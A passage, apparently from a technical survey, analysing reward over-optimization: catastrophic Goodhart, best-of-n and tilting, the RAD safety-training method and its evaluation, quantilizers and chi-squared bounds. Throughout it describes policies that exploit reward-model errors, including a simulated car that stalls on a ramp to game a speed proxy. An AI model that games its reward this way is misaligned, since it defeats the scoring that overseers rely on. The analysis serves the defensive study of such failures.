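This trick doesn't work when the reference distribution is light-tailed. By Theorem 2, a limit on KL divergence then also limits the average, and the change in the average goes to zero as the KL divergence does. Together, the two theorems imply that when the error is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence near zero, while its average true value barely differs from the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

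The policy in their proof also passes the dominance test. It multiplies the probability of each output by one factor if the output scores below the threshold and by a larger factor if it scores above. The multiplier never falls as the score rises, so the policy dominates the reference policy on U. A developer would see a huge gain in average score, a tiny KL divergence and a valid certificate of dominance on the proxy, but true outcomes would not improve.

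"Catastrophic" here means that the true average is no better than the reference policy's. If the error is independent of true value, this policy still dominates the reference policy on V, though only barely, because independent error can't undo dominance under a multiplier of this kind. A tail guarantee is at risk when the error depends on true value. If the outputs scoring above 1,000 were also the most harmful ones, the policy in the example would raise the probability of that harm from one in a million to one in a hundred.

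Maximizing an average of unbounded scores creates pressure to produce rare, extreme exploits, and heavy tails suggest that requiring improvement at every quantile does not. A few extreme scores can raise the average without limit but barely change the middle of the distribution. In the example, the average score rises elevenfold while the median moves from 1.414 to 1.421, so a developer who required a margin of 0.1 at the median would reject this policy. To meet a margin at most quantiles through scoring errors alone, a policy would have to use exploits in a large share of its outputs, where a small audit would be more likely to find them.

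Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tail problem. Squeezing scores into a fixed range with a strictly increasing function preserves the order of outputs, so every dominance comparison stays the same, but it can greatly change which policy maximizes the average. They also warn that squeezing can introduce an error. For example, if a trading agent's rewards are clipped to a fixed range, its reward doesn't depend on how far a huge gain or loss goes beyond that range.

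#### Why light tails are not enough

Theorem 4, the optimistic counterpart, shows that if true value V and error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average true value under exponential tilting grows without limit as β goes to zero. Tilting multiplies the probability of each output by e^(V/β) · e^(X/β) and then normalizes. Suppose both factors have finite averages. Because X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of V, and normalization cancels it. The policy's distribution of true value is then exactly what it would have been with a perfect score.

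Independent error harms best-of-n more. Gui and colleagues prove that when true value V has an upper limit, best-of-n approaches that limit if the errors are normal, but levels off below it if they follow a Laplace distribution of scale b. It levels off at the average V under tilting on V itself with β = b, which is lower when the scorer is noisier. Dominance on V holds in both cases.

These results depend mainly on the assumption that error is independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge real reward models seem to violate. They give an example to show that weaker assumptions may not be enough. In it, true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exactly right for outputs whose value is below −1 or above 1, and has normal error with variance 4 for those in between. The error averages zero at every level of true value, and its tails are light. Yet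 as the score rises, the average true value approaches a limit, whereas with independent normal error it would keep growing. This happens because a very high score is much more likely to come from an output in the noisy middle range, with a large error, than from a truly exceptional one. The limit is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because outputs at the top of the noisy range need the smallest error to reach a given score.

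Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The distributions looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, where the shape was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for Llama's outputs, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it for 1% of outputs would require a KL divergence of 13.4 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

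This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical risk for that reward model, though the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences and doesn't rule out higher scores elsewhere. Light tails also did not make Starling safe to optimize. It is one of the six failures that Gui and colleagues found in code generation. Choosing the best of 32 programs by Starling's score produced a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing one at random. Because correctness takes only two values, this lower rate means that dominance on V failed, and no heavy tail was needed for that to happen.

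Kwa and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, where true reward fell although open reward models appear to be light-tailed. They think this probably happened because high-error outputs also tend to have low true value. Researchers can't detect this from the shape of the score distribution, which contains no information about V. In Gui and colleagues' tests, the spread of the highest scores did worse than chance at identifying the cases where less selection would have helped. Labels on the top-scoring responses and ordinary ranking accuracy both identified these cases very well.

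The competition between upper tails that Yano and colleagues described is also a comparison between correct and incorrect answers, and developers without labels can only estimate it. *Best-of-Tails* uses "heavy tail" differently from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, to mean that many responses score close to a fixed maximum. Its advice to select more cautiously when tails are heavy therefore doesn't apply directly to the distributions in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

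### Methods that target quantiles and tail probabilities

Some recent training methods target specific parts of the reward distribution. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents quantile-guided alignment, which lets users specify an improvement at any quantile, for one reward or several at once. The method enforces these improvements by adding terms to the reward used in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. In experiments on conversation and code generation, it improved quality in the targeted tails while maintaining overall performance.

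Requiring improvement at a quantile means requiring a margin over the reference policy. The reference policy doesn't meet that requirement, so the method adds real optimization pressure. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is learned, so the required improvement is in learned scores. By the reasoning of the missed-harm example, raising the low quantiles should be fairly safe if the reward model recognizes most of the harm that matters, but raising the highest quantiles is riskier.

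*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces TailRL, a method that targets the upper tail of the reward distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, let p(τ) be the probability that an output's reward exceeds τ. The average reward is ∫p(τ)dτ, but TailRL maximizes ∫log p(τ)dτ instead. Because the derivative of log p is 1/p, raising the probability of a reward level that the policy reaches once in 100 attempts counts 100 times as much as the same increase at a level it always reaches. The gradient also equals a sum of best-of-k gradients over all k, each weighted by 1/k, which is why the trained policies benefit more from repeated sampling.

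Their experiments use rewards that are computed rather than learned: the overlap between a predicted box and the true one, the progress and length of a path through a maze, the position of a click on a screen, and the speed of a program that passes its tests. An output with a very high reward is therefore usually as good as its reward indicates, apart from defects such as bugs that the tests miss.

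The program experiment shows how much the choice of tail matters even when the reward is exact. The policy had to rewrite slow programs, and the reward was the speedup, or 0 if the rewrite failed a test. Two standard methods learned to copy the input, which earns a reward of 1, and over 98% of their programs passed the tests. TailRL reached an average reward of 2.92, and its best program out of 1,024 was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original. But it also produced more programs that failed, so it doesn't dominate the copying policies. A developer who cared most about avoiding broken programs would choose to copy.

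TailRL's weighting would be much more dangerous with a learned reward, because it gives more weight to rarer high scores, and a learned score can't distinguish a rare success from a rare scoring error. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is an exploit that scores above everything else. TailRL estimates its gradient from a group of outputs, and the group size limits how heavily it can weight a rare score level. With a group of 16, it would weight the levels that only the exploit reaches about 16 times as heavily as ordinary training does.

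## A dominance-constrained training method and how its results were judged

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a training method that applies a dominance comparison to a learned cost. RAD maximizes a learned helpfulness reward, with the usual KL penalty, and requires the new policy's costs to improve on the reference policy's by a set amount across the quantiles. The researchers judged the results first with the cost model used in training, then with a language model that had no role in training.

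### The cost model and the baseline

RAD builds on *Safe RLHF*, which limits the average learned cost and serves as the baseline in the experiments. Its annotators called a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and they also picked the more harmful response in each pair. The cost model C learns from both kinds of data. Each comparison contributes the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and each labeled response contributes

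−log σ(s · C(y)), where s = +1 if y is harmful and −1 if it is harmless.

The second term fixes the zero point, as if each response were compared with an imaginary one on the border between safe and harmful. On held-out data, the cost model trained on all rounds of data ranked 70% of pairs correctly and classified 86% of responses correctly.

The RAD researchers say they followed this procedure, but they describe their cost model's loss as the standard Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. Their counts of "safe" responses have a clear meaning only if they also used the label term.

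Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, criticize cost models of this kind. They found that one such model gave an unsafe score to a response that told a novelist that picking a lock requires a lockpick and advised calling a locksmith. They blame sensitivity to keywords, which can also let harmful answers pass if they avoid the flagged words. They add that comparisons can outweigh labels, since five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. A safe response can then get an unsafe score because it lost comparisons to even safer ones. They were promoting a rival method, but a policy can learn to exploit errors like these.

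### A floor under the gains

Let Q(q) now be a quantile of learned cost, so lower is better. RAD adds up the gaps at all quantiles where the new policy has the lower cost, and requires the total to reach a threshold κ:

G = ∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

The gaps where the new policy has the higher cost form a second total, which the constraint leaves out:

L = ∫₀¹ max(Q_new(q) − Q_ref(q), 0) dq.

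Dominance on the learned cost means L = 0. RAD's constraint sets a minimum for G but no maximum for L, so a policy can satisfy it without dominating the reference policy, even on the learned cost. Suppose each policy has five equally likely costs and κ = 10, the value used in the experiments.

| Policy | Costs, lowest to highest | Mean | Gains G | Losses L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 | 0 | – | – |
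| Uneven | −21, −19, −12, −2, 24 | −6 | 10 | 4 |
| Even | −9, −7, −5, −3, −1 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

The uneven policy meets the constraint, although its worst cost is six times the reference policy's. The even policy dominates the reference policy and has no unsafe outputs, but it fails the constraint because its gains are too small.

The difference G − L is the fall in average cost, so G is always at least as large as that fall. The researchers gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 on average cost, to match κ = 10, because the reference policy's average was about 0. Any policy that meets this limit lowers average cost by at least about 10, so its G is also at least about 10. With equal weight on all quantiles, RAD's constraint therefore allows every policy that the average constraint allows, along with others such as the uneven policy, whose average of −6 would fail the Safe RLHF limit. This makes the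 safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described, where very safe responses offset harmful ones, easier under RAD's constraint than under the average constraint it replaces.

The paper acknowledges the missing condition: its guarantee that risk falls by at least κ holds when the "reverse violations", here called L, are zero. The researchers expect L to approach zero as training converges. This is plausible, because a policy that steadily moves probability from harmful responses to harmless ones may improve at every quantile. However, the constraint does not force L to approach zero.

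Unlike dominance, G also depends on the sizes of cost differences, so doubling every cost doubles G. Preference data barely constrain gaps as large as 10 points, so the requirement set by κ depends partly on cost differences that the cost model has mostly extrapolated.

Penalizing violations of dominance would have enforced it more directly. Melnyk and colleagues, whose transport technique RAD adopts, take this approach. One penalty they suggest is the squared shortfall from a positive margin at each quantile, which is zero only if the distribution meant to dominate leads by at least that margin at every quantile. They apply it to the policy's probabilities for chosen and rejected responses in preference data, not to the scores of the policy's own outputs. Wang and colleagues set a separate target for each quantile, which also prevents a large gain at one quantile from making up for a missing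 gain at another.

### From sorted costs to a training signal

*Optimal transport* is the problem of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Suppose each output of the new policy is paired with one output of the reference policy, and each pair's penalty is the amount by which the reference output's cost exceeds the new one's, or zero if it doesn't. The smallest average penalty over all complete pairings is exactly G. For distributions on a line, pairing the outputs in order of cost, lowest with lowest and highest with highest, achieves this minimum. Melnyk and colleagues take the underlying theorem, which holds for any convex penalty, from a textbook by Santambrogio.

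Sorting would be enough to compute G, but G's gradient can jump when a small change in costs alters the best pairing. RAD therefore adds entropic regularization, a small bonus for spreading each output over several partners, which makes the best pairing unique and lets it change smoothly. Sinkhorn iteration finds this pairing by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix until they add up to the right totals.

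Ignoring the slight smoothing, the gradient gives each response a bonus proportional to the share of quantiles that lie at or above its cost *and* at which the new policy is already ahead. With the uneven policy, a response costing −21 gets 4/5 of the maximum bonus, one costing −2 gets 1/5, and responses costing 5 or 100 get nothing. The bonus still encourages moving probability from harmful to harmless responses. But it doesn't distinguish a bad response from a catastrophic one when both cost more than the highest quantile at which the policy is ahead. The preference between those responses depends on helpfulness and the KL penalty.

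One approximation further weakens the signal in the tails. The exact gradient of a quantile includes a factor of one over the density of costs at that point, which RAD omits because the density is unknown. Costs are sparse in the tails, so the omitted factor is large there. Training therefore puts less pressure on extreme quantiles, relative to the middle, than the exact gradient would. The researchers also sample only two responses per prompt, although they pool samples across processors before computing quantiles.

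### Weights and spectral risk measures

The other variants of RAD multiply the gap at each quantile by a weight w(q), where the weights average 1. They correspond to *spectral risk measures*, which are weighted averages of the quantiles:

ρ(C) = ∫₀¹ w(q) Q(q) dq.

In the experiments, CVaR gives the worst tenth of costs a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 0. The linear weights are 2q and the power weights are 3q². The exponential weights rise about twentyfold from the lowest cost to the highest, and the Wang weights come from insurance pricing. Another variant targets only the 90th percentile, known as value at risk (VaR), using a narrow bell curve around it. VaR is not a spectral risk measure, but it fits the same formula.

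For any weights, the fall in risk equals the weighted gains minus the weighted losses, so the constraint guarantees a fall of at least κ if the weighted losses are zero. CVaR weights would exclude the uneven policy, because it makes no gains in the worst tenth of costs. They would not exclude a policy that improved most of that tenth but made the worst hundredth far worse, and they place no limit on the other nine tenths. Tail weighting changes which costs the policy is pushed to reduce, with the risks from scoring errors described earlier, but the constraint still requires only a minimum weighted gain and allows losses.

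### The results under two judges

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to follow instructions, then used the result as both the starting model and the reference policy. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmfulness. They ran each method with three random seeds.

They first used the cost model from training to count safe responses to the BeaverTails test prompts. For the second test, they took prompts from HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content that they had not used to train or select any model. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to judge which of two responses to each prompt was less harmful. The remaining comparisons in the table were ties.

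| Model | Safe, by cost model | Wins / losses against starting model | Wins / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | 68.1% / 11.5% | – |
| RAD, uniform | 92% | 67.1% / 25.1% | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 76.6% / 12.7% | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 72.9% / 11.4% | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 75.3% / 12.4% | 34.2% / 28.9% |
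| RAD, Wang | 96% | 67.3% / 19.3% | 24.7% / 25.5% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 71.0% / 14.1% | 30.4% / 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 74.7% / 12.7% | 28.0% / 19.9% |

The researchers conclude that RAD consistently gives a higher share of safe responses than the baselines, but only five of its seven variants beat Safe RLHF. The uniform variant, which is the closest to plain dominance, is one of the two that don't, though its share of safe responses varied by 5 percentage points between seeds. According to the reward model, the CVaR, VaR and linear variants were less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the others were about as helpful.

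The paper also reports a "dominance difference", which is G − L. Without weights, this is the difference in average cost, so it can be positive without dominance, as with the uneven policy, which would get +6. By this measure, the uniform variant lowered average cost about 6% more than Safe RLHF did, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Reporting L separately, with the starting model as the reference, would have shown whether the trained policies dominated that model on the learned cost.

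#### Improvement over the starting model

A certificate concerns how the trained policy compares with the reference policy, and the independent evidence on that comparison is favorable. Every variant won between 67% and 77% of comparisons with the reference policy, which was the starting model, and lost between 11% and 25%. The judge and the prompts both differed from those used in training, so a policy that had merely learned to exploit errors in its cost model would be unlikely to do so well.

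Human labels from the original Safe RLHF experiments support the same conclusion. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Because each label is either safe or harmful, this drop amounts to dominance on the labeled outcome, at least on those evaluation prompts. Safe RLHF achieved it with a constraint on average cost. But Safe RLHF also collected new labels and retrained the cost model in each round, which tends to reduce over-optimization, while the RAD experiments used a fixed cost model.

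The wins do not establish dominance on true harm. Suppose the reference policy's response to each of 100 prompts has a harm of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. A new policy's responses have a harm of 4 on 73 prompts, 5 on 16 prompts and 10 on 11 prompts. The new policy has almost the same record of wins, ties and losses as the CVaR variant, and a lower average harm than the reference policy, but 11% of its responses are worse than any of the reference policy's. A judge that only picks the less harmful response would produce the same record if those losses were trivial.

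The judge may also miss harm. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human labels on 200 responses, 100 that the model had labeled safe and 100 that it had labeled unsafe. The labels matched on 93% of the responses, a higher rate than for the three other judges tested. But humans considered 13 of the "safe" responses unsafe, and only one of the "unsafe" responses safe. If the cost model misses the same kinds of harm, neither test would detect a policy that produced more of it.

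#### The close result against Safe RLHF

The cost model classifies 3% of the CVaR variant's responses as unsafe, compared with 7% for Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, with an independent judge, the variant wins 28.6% of comparisons and loses 24.9%, so its lead appears smaller. One could conclude that RAD had over-optimized the cost model.

The two tests use different measures, however. If a judge distinguished only safe from unsafe responses, wins minus losses would equal the difference between the two shares of safe responses. For the CVaR variant, that difference is 4 percentage points on BeaverTails, and its net lead on HarmBench is 3.7. The power variant's lead grows from 3 points to 9.7, and the VaR variant goes from 5 points behind to 7.8 ahead. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o-mini can also prefer one response when both are safe or both are unsafe, but it shows no general decline from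 BeaverTails to HarmBench. The uniform variant was already slightly behind by the cost model's count.

Even if RAD had clearly lost ground to Safe RLHF, the reason would be hard to identify, because the judge and the prompts changed together. HarmBench prompts are adversarial, and an advantage on ordinary prompts might not carry over to them. Safe RLHF was also trained with the same cost model, so over-optimization could have harmed it as well. The choice of judge matters most when two models are close. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared GPT and Llama judges on 16 small models' HarmBench responses. The judges directly contradicted each other on only 4% of responses, but they also disagreed about which responses were ambiguous, which was enough to change the models' rankings substantially. A different judge could plausibly reverse the result between RAD and Safe RLHF, but probably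 not the result between RAD and the starting model.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers would have to vary the judge, the prompts and the amount of training separately to find out whether over-optimization reduces RAD's lead. Two earlier studies of reward models provide part of the design. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measures accuracy when the prompts, the responses or both differ from the training data, and *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tests the same two shifts separately. Optimizing a policy shifts the responses, and moving from BeaverTails to HarmBench also shifts the prompts.

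The researchers would save copies of the RAD and Safe RLHF policies at several points in training and have each copy answer both sets of prompts. Both judges would then compare the same pairs of responses, with the cost model selecting the response with the lower cost. The explanations predict different patterns in RAD's lead over Safe RLHF.

| Explanation | Same prompts, different judges | Same judge, different prompts | As training continues |
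|---|---|---|---|
| RAD over-optimizes more | Smaller lead under GPT-4o-mini | Little change | Cost model's verdict improves while GPT-4o-mini's stalls or gets worse |
| HarmBench is harder | Little change | Smaller lead on HarmBench | No growing gap between judges |
| The judges use different standards | Smaller lead under GPT-4o-mini | Little change | Gap between judges present early and roughly constant |

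Over-optimization and a difference in standards look alike at any single point in training, so the last column is needed to tell them apart. Also comparing each copy with the starting model would show over-optimization that affects RAD and Safe RLHF equally. Human labels on some of the responses, especially those where the judges disagree, would show which judge was right.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, including three of RAD's four authors, later ran one part of such an experiment on other methods in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). They used two judges to evaluate responses to the same 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. One was GPT-4o-mini, and the other was the Safe RLHF project's pair of reward and cost models, which they had not used for training or selection. The two judges ranked the methods in broadly the same order, and both ranked Safe RLHF first.

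GPT-4o-mini and the separate helpfulness and cost models gave different results for best-of-n, which selected responses by helpfulness minus λ times learned cost. For a Llama model, raising λ from 0 to 0.6 made the selected responses much less harmful according to the separate cost model, but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini scoring helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly one quality. Across all methods and settings, its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. The researchers recommend relying on the separate models.

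That explanation is reasonable, but an error shared by the two cost models would produce the same pattern. The separate cost model was trained on labels collected under the same annotation scheme as BeaverTails, so it may overrate the same responses as the cost model used for selection. Human labels on the responses selected at λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 could distinguish the two explanations. If people also found the λ = 0.6 responses much less harmful, GPT-4o-mini would be the less reliable judge of this trade-off.

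## What protection comes from staying close to the reference policy

Two reward models can share a mistake that comparing their scores will not reveal. A developer can still limit the damage by keeping the new policy close to the reference policy. The transfer argument needed premises about scoring errors, such as a known limit on their size, and developers can rarely defend those premises for outputs that the reference policy seldom produces. Limiting the distance between the policies requires no such premises, because it concerns only the probabilities they assign to outputs.

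### The density-ratio bound

The *density ratio* of an output is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Suppose that no output has a ratio above C. Then for any set A of outputs, such as clinical notes with a dangerous dose,

P_new(A) = Σ π(y) ≤ C · Σ π_ref(y) = C · P_ref(A),

where both sums run over the outputs in A. No bad event becomes more than C times likelier, even if the reward model gives it the highest score and nobody has thought of it.

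If A contains the outputs with V at or below a threshold t, the bound becomes P_new(V ≤ t) ≤ C · P_ref(V ≤ t), a weakened form of dominance on V. In terms of quantiles, this means Q_new(q) ≥ Q_ref(q/C). With C = 2, the new policy's 10th percentile is at least as high as the reference policy's 5th, and the average of its worst 10% is at least the reference policy's average over its worst 5%. The bound guarantees full dominance only if C = 1, which only the reference policy satisfies.

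Best-of-n has C = n. It can return an output in A only if at least one of the n draws is in A. If p is the reference probability of A, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. The example with one exploit in a hundred reaches the bound 1 − (1 − p)^n at every n, so no tighter bound is possible without some information about the scores.

Exponential tilting multiplies an output's probability by exp(U/β)/Z. If all scores lie within a range of width B, then C is at most exp(B/β). For B = 1, this bound is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The largest actual ratio is often much smaller, and a developer can estimate it because Z is the average of exp(U/β) over reference outputs. If reference scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest ratio at β = 0.1 is only about 10. If scores have no upper limit, there may be no finite C.

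Tilting also limits how much an error in a single score can matter. If an output has probability s, and its score rises by σ while all other scores stay the same, its probability grows by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)·e^(−σ/β)).

Dandapanthula and colleagues use this factor in a sampling method designed to counter reward hacking. They cap σ at S so that the factor never exceeds e^(S/β). At β = 0.5, an error of one point makes a very rare output 7.4 times as likely, but makes an output with a 50% probability only 1.8 times as likely.

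### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed the *quantilizer*, a policy with this kind of bound built in. It ranks the reference policy's outputs by score and samples at random from the top fraction q, so C = 1/q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, motivates the idea with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. For any cost that is never negative, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost at most ten times that of the reference policy.

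If a policy's probability ratios to the reference policy are at most C = 1/q, it can place at most P_ref(U > t)/q of its outputs above a score t, capped at 100%. The quantilizer reaches this limit at every t, so it stochastically dominates every other policy with the same C on the proxy U. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and C = 10, its average score is 0.95, compared with 0.91 for best-of-10. But if exploits have the highest scores and make up 1% of the reference policy's outputs, they make up 10% of the quantilizer's outputs at q = 0.1 and all of them at q = 0.01.

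Quantilizers, best-of-n and tilting all dominate the reference policy on the proxy score, but the density-ratio bound does not depend on that dominance. A policy that draws two outputs and returns the one with the *lower* score also has C = 2, so it has the same protection against unforeseen harm as best-of-2, even though the reference policy dominates it on U. A policy that always returns the highest-scoring possible output dominates the reference policy on U but has no useful C.

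### When the bound is too weak to help

The bound is useless once C · p reaches 1. Even under the slightly sharper formula for best-of-n, an event with 1% probability under the reference policy can reach 47% at n = 64.

A small C also gives little protection if the reference policy's rare outputs are disastrous. Suppose the reference policy causes one disaster per million answers, and the assistant gives a million answers a day. With C = 10, the bound allows ten disasters a day. *when to use quantilization* states the necessary assumption that the people who supply the reference behavior do not often commit the failures they forget to penalize. It argues that nobody can assure good performance without an assumption of this kind.

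Protection also depends on how common good outputs are. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes an agent that chooses at random among states whose observed reward exceeds some level, and the paper's bounds depend heavily on how common high-reward states are. If 100 states qualify and 5 of them are corrupt, with a true reward of 0, the average true reward is at least 95% of that level. If only 6 states qualify and 5 are corrupt, the guaranteed average drops to a sixth of that level.

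Under Taylor's proposal, as under any per-step limit, the protection weakens quickly over repeated choices. If C = 2 at each of 20 steps, the agent can make a sequence of actions 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

Ordinary training with a KL penalty doesn't enforce any bound C on the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). As the case of heavy-tailed scores showed, KL divergence can stay small while a few ratios become enormous. A developer can compute the ratio for each output the new policy produces, but the largest ratio may belong to an output that hasn't appeared yet. One remedy is to keep each output with probability min(1, C·π_ref(y)/π(y)) and otherwise draw again. If this filter keeps a fraction a of the draws, no ratio in the filtered policy exceeds C/a.

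### A guarantee for the average

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) add one assumption about the score U, which lets them guarantee improvement rather than just limit harm. They call U an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation with V is r > 0 under the reference policy. U may differ from V by any amount on outputs that the reference policy rarely or never produces. They say *reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower average V than the reference policy.

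They measure distance by *chi-squared divergence*, the average over the new policy's outputs of the density ratio minus 1. For agents that act over many steps, they compare *occupancy measures*, which record how much of its time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. For a language model that writes one answer, this reduces to comparing the output distributions. Their Theorem 5.1 applies to any policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does. If σ_U and σ_V are the standard deviations of score and true outcome under the reference policy, then

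(E_new[V] − E_ref[V])/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ (E_new[U] − E_ref[U])/σ_U − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ].

The proof starts by rescaling U and V to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The quantity D = U − rV then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under that policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to a policy at chi-squared divergence χ² from the reference policy changes the average of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of χ² and that quantity's variance under the reference policy. The average of D therefore rises by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), and any further rise in the average of U must come from V.

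If each exploit scores 1.1 in the example with one exploit in a hundred, the correlation between score and true value is 0.93. The theorem then gives the following guarantees for best-of-n.

| n | Share of exploits | Guaranteed change in mean V | Actual change in mean V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | +0.114 | +0.158 |
| 10 | 9.6% | +0.212 | +0.327 |
| 48 | 38.3% | +0.003 | +0.110 |
| 64 | 47.4% | −0.067 | +0.023 |

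The theorem guarantees a higher mean true outcome up to n = 48, but it doesn't cover the quantiles. Dominance on V already fails at n = 2, and at n = 48, where the guarantee still holds, the policy returns a worthless output more than a third of the time.

The developer also has to know r. A reward model whose mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of V has a correlation of at least 1 − ε with V, so ordinary reward-model training tends to produce a high r. But r is harder to measure when the errors are rare. In the example, a sample of 100 reference outputs has a 37% chance of containing no exploits, in which case the developer would estimate r = 1 and the penalty term would be zero.

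Even when r is high, there may be no policy with a positive guarantee. For every r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves on the reference in both proxy and true reward, but no policy gets a lower bound above zero. A developer who maximized the bound in such a case would do no harm, but might keep the reference policy.

#### Results in traffic, medicine and language

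One way to apply the theorem is to subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy score during training. Laidlaw and colleagues do this by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's behavior from the reference policy's, and they use it to estimate the density ratio. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO) and tested it in settings where optimizing the proxy alone leads to reward hacking.

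In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars merge onto a highway. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short commute. Without a penalty, a car learned to stop on the ramp forever, which blocked the cars behind it and kept highway traffic flowing. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omits the political damage from some lockdown decisions. In the glucose simulation, the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health. For the language model, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

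| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The glucose result shows why the choice of distance matters for agents. If a policy gives slightly less insulin each time, each dose looks ordinary, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This drift increases a penalty on occupancy, which depends on the states the policy reaches, but hardly affects a penalty on actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad class based on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

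For the language model, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so the gain comes from replacing KL with chi-squared divergence. The heavy-tail example, which raised the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1% at a KL divergence of only 0.08, has a chi-squared divergence of about 100. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models with the reference, the median win rate was slightly higher with the chi-squared penalty (52.8%) than with KL (51.5%). The chi-squared runs were also more reliable, with none falling below 52%, whereas one of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of comparisons.

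These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each penalty weight using the true reward, which a developer could not observe. In the traffic and glucose simulations, the best weight for the occupancy penalty was a fifth of σ_U. Under the theorem, the weight should be σ_U·√(1 − r²), which equals a fifth of σ_U only when r is about 0.98. The penalty evidently works, but the experiments don't establish that the theorem's guarantee was positive for the policies that did best. The language model's "true" reward is also a learned score, and the researchers chose not to train on it directly because they found that a policy could hack it too.

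### A limit on one bad event from chi-squared divergence

The inequality behind Theorem 5.1 also gives a limit on harm that requires no correlation. Apply it to a quantity that is 1 for outputs in A and 0 otherwise. Its reference variance is p(1 − p), where p = P_ref(A), so

|P_new(A) − P_ref(A)| ≤ √(χ² · p(1 − p)).

Mroueh proves that the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 1/3 for n = 2. If an event has a 1% probability under the reference policy, its probability under best-of-2 can then be at most 1% + 5.7% = 6.7%. The density-ratio bound is tighter, at 2%. The chi-squared bound is tighter only for events with a reference probability above 1/(2n), which is 25% for best-of-2.

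The gap widens as the event becomes rarer. For a one-in-a-million event, a chi-squared divergence of 1/3 permits a rise by a factor of nearly 600, whereas C = 2 permits a doubling. Chi-squared divergence penalizes large ratios more heavily than KL does, but it is still an average, so a tiny set of outputs can have a very large ratio without affecting it much.

Chi-squared divergence is easier to estimate from samples than the largest density ratio, because the output with that ratio may never be sampled. Extreme ratios still make the estimate unstable, so Laidlaw and colleagues discard the top and bottom 1% of estimated ratios before averaging. This is a sensible way to stabilize training, but it also removes the outputs most relevant to a guarantee about rare harm.

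### Optimizing against the worst correlated reward

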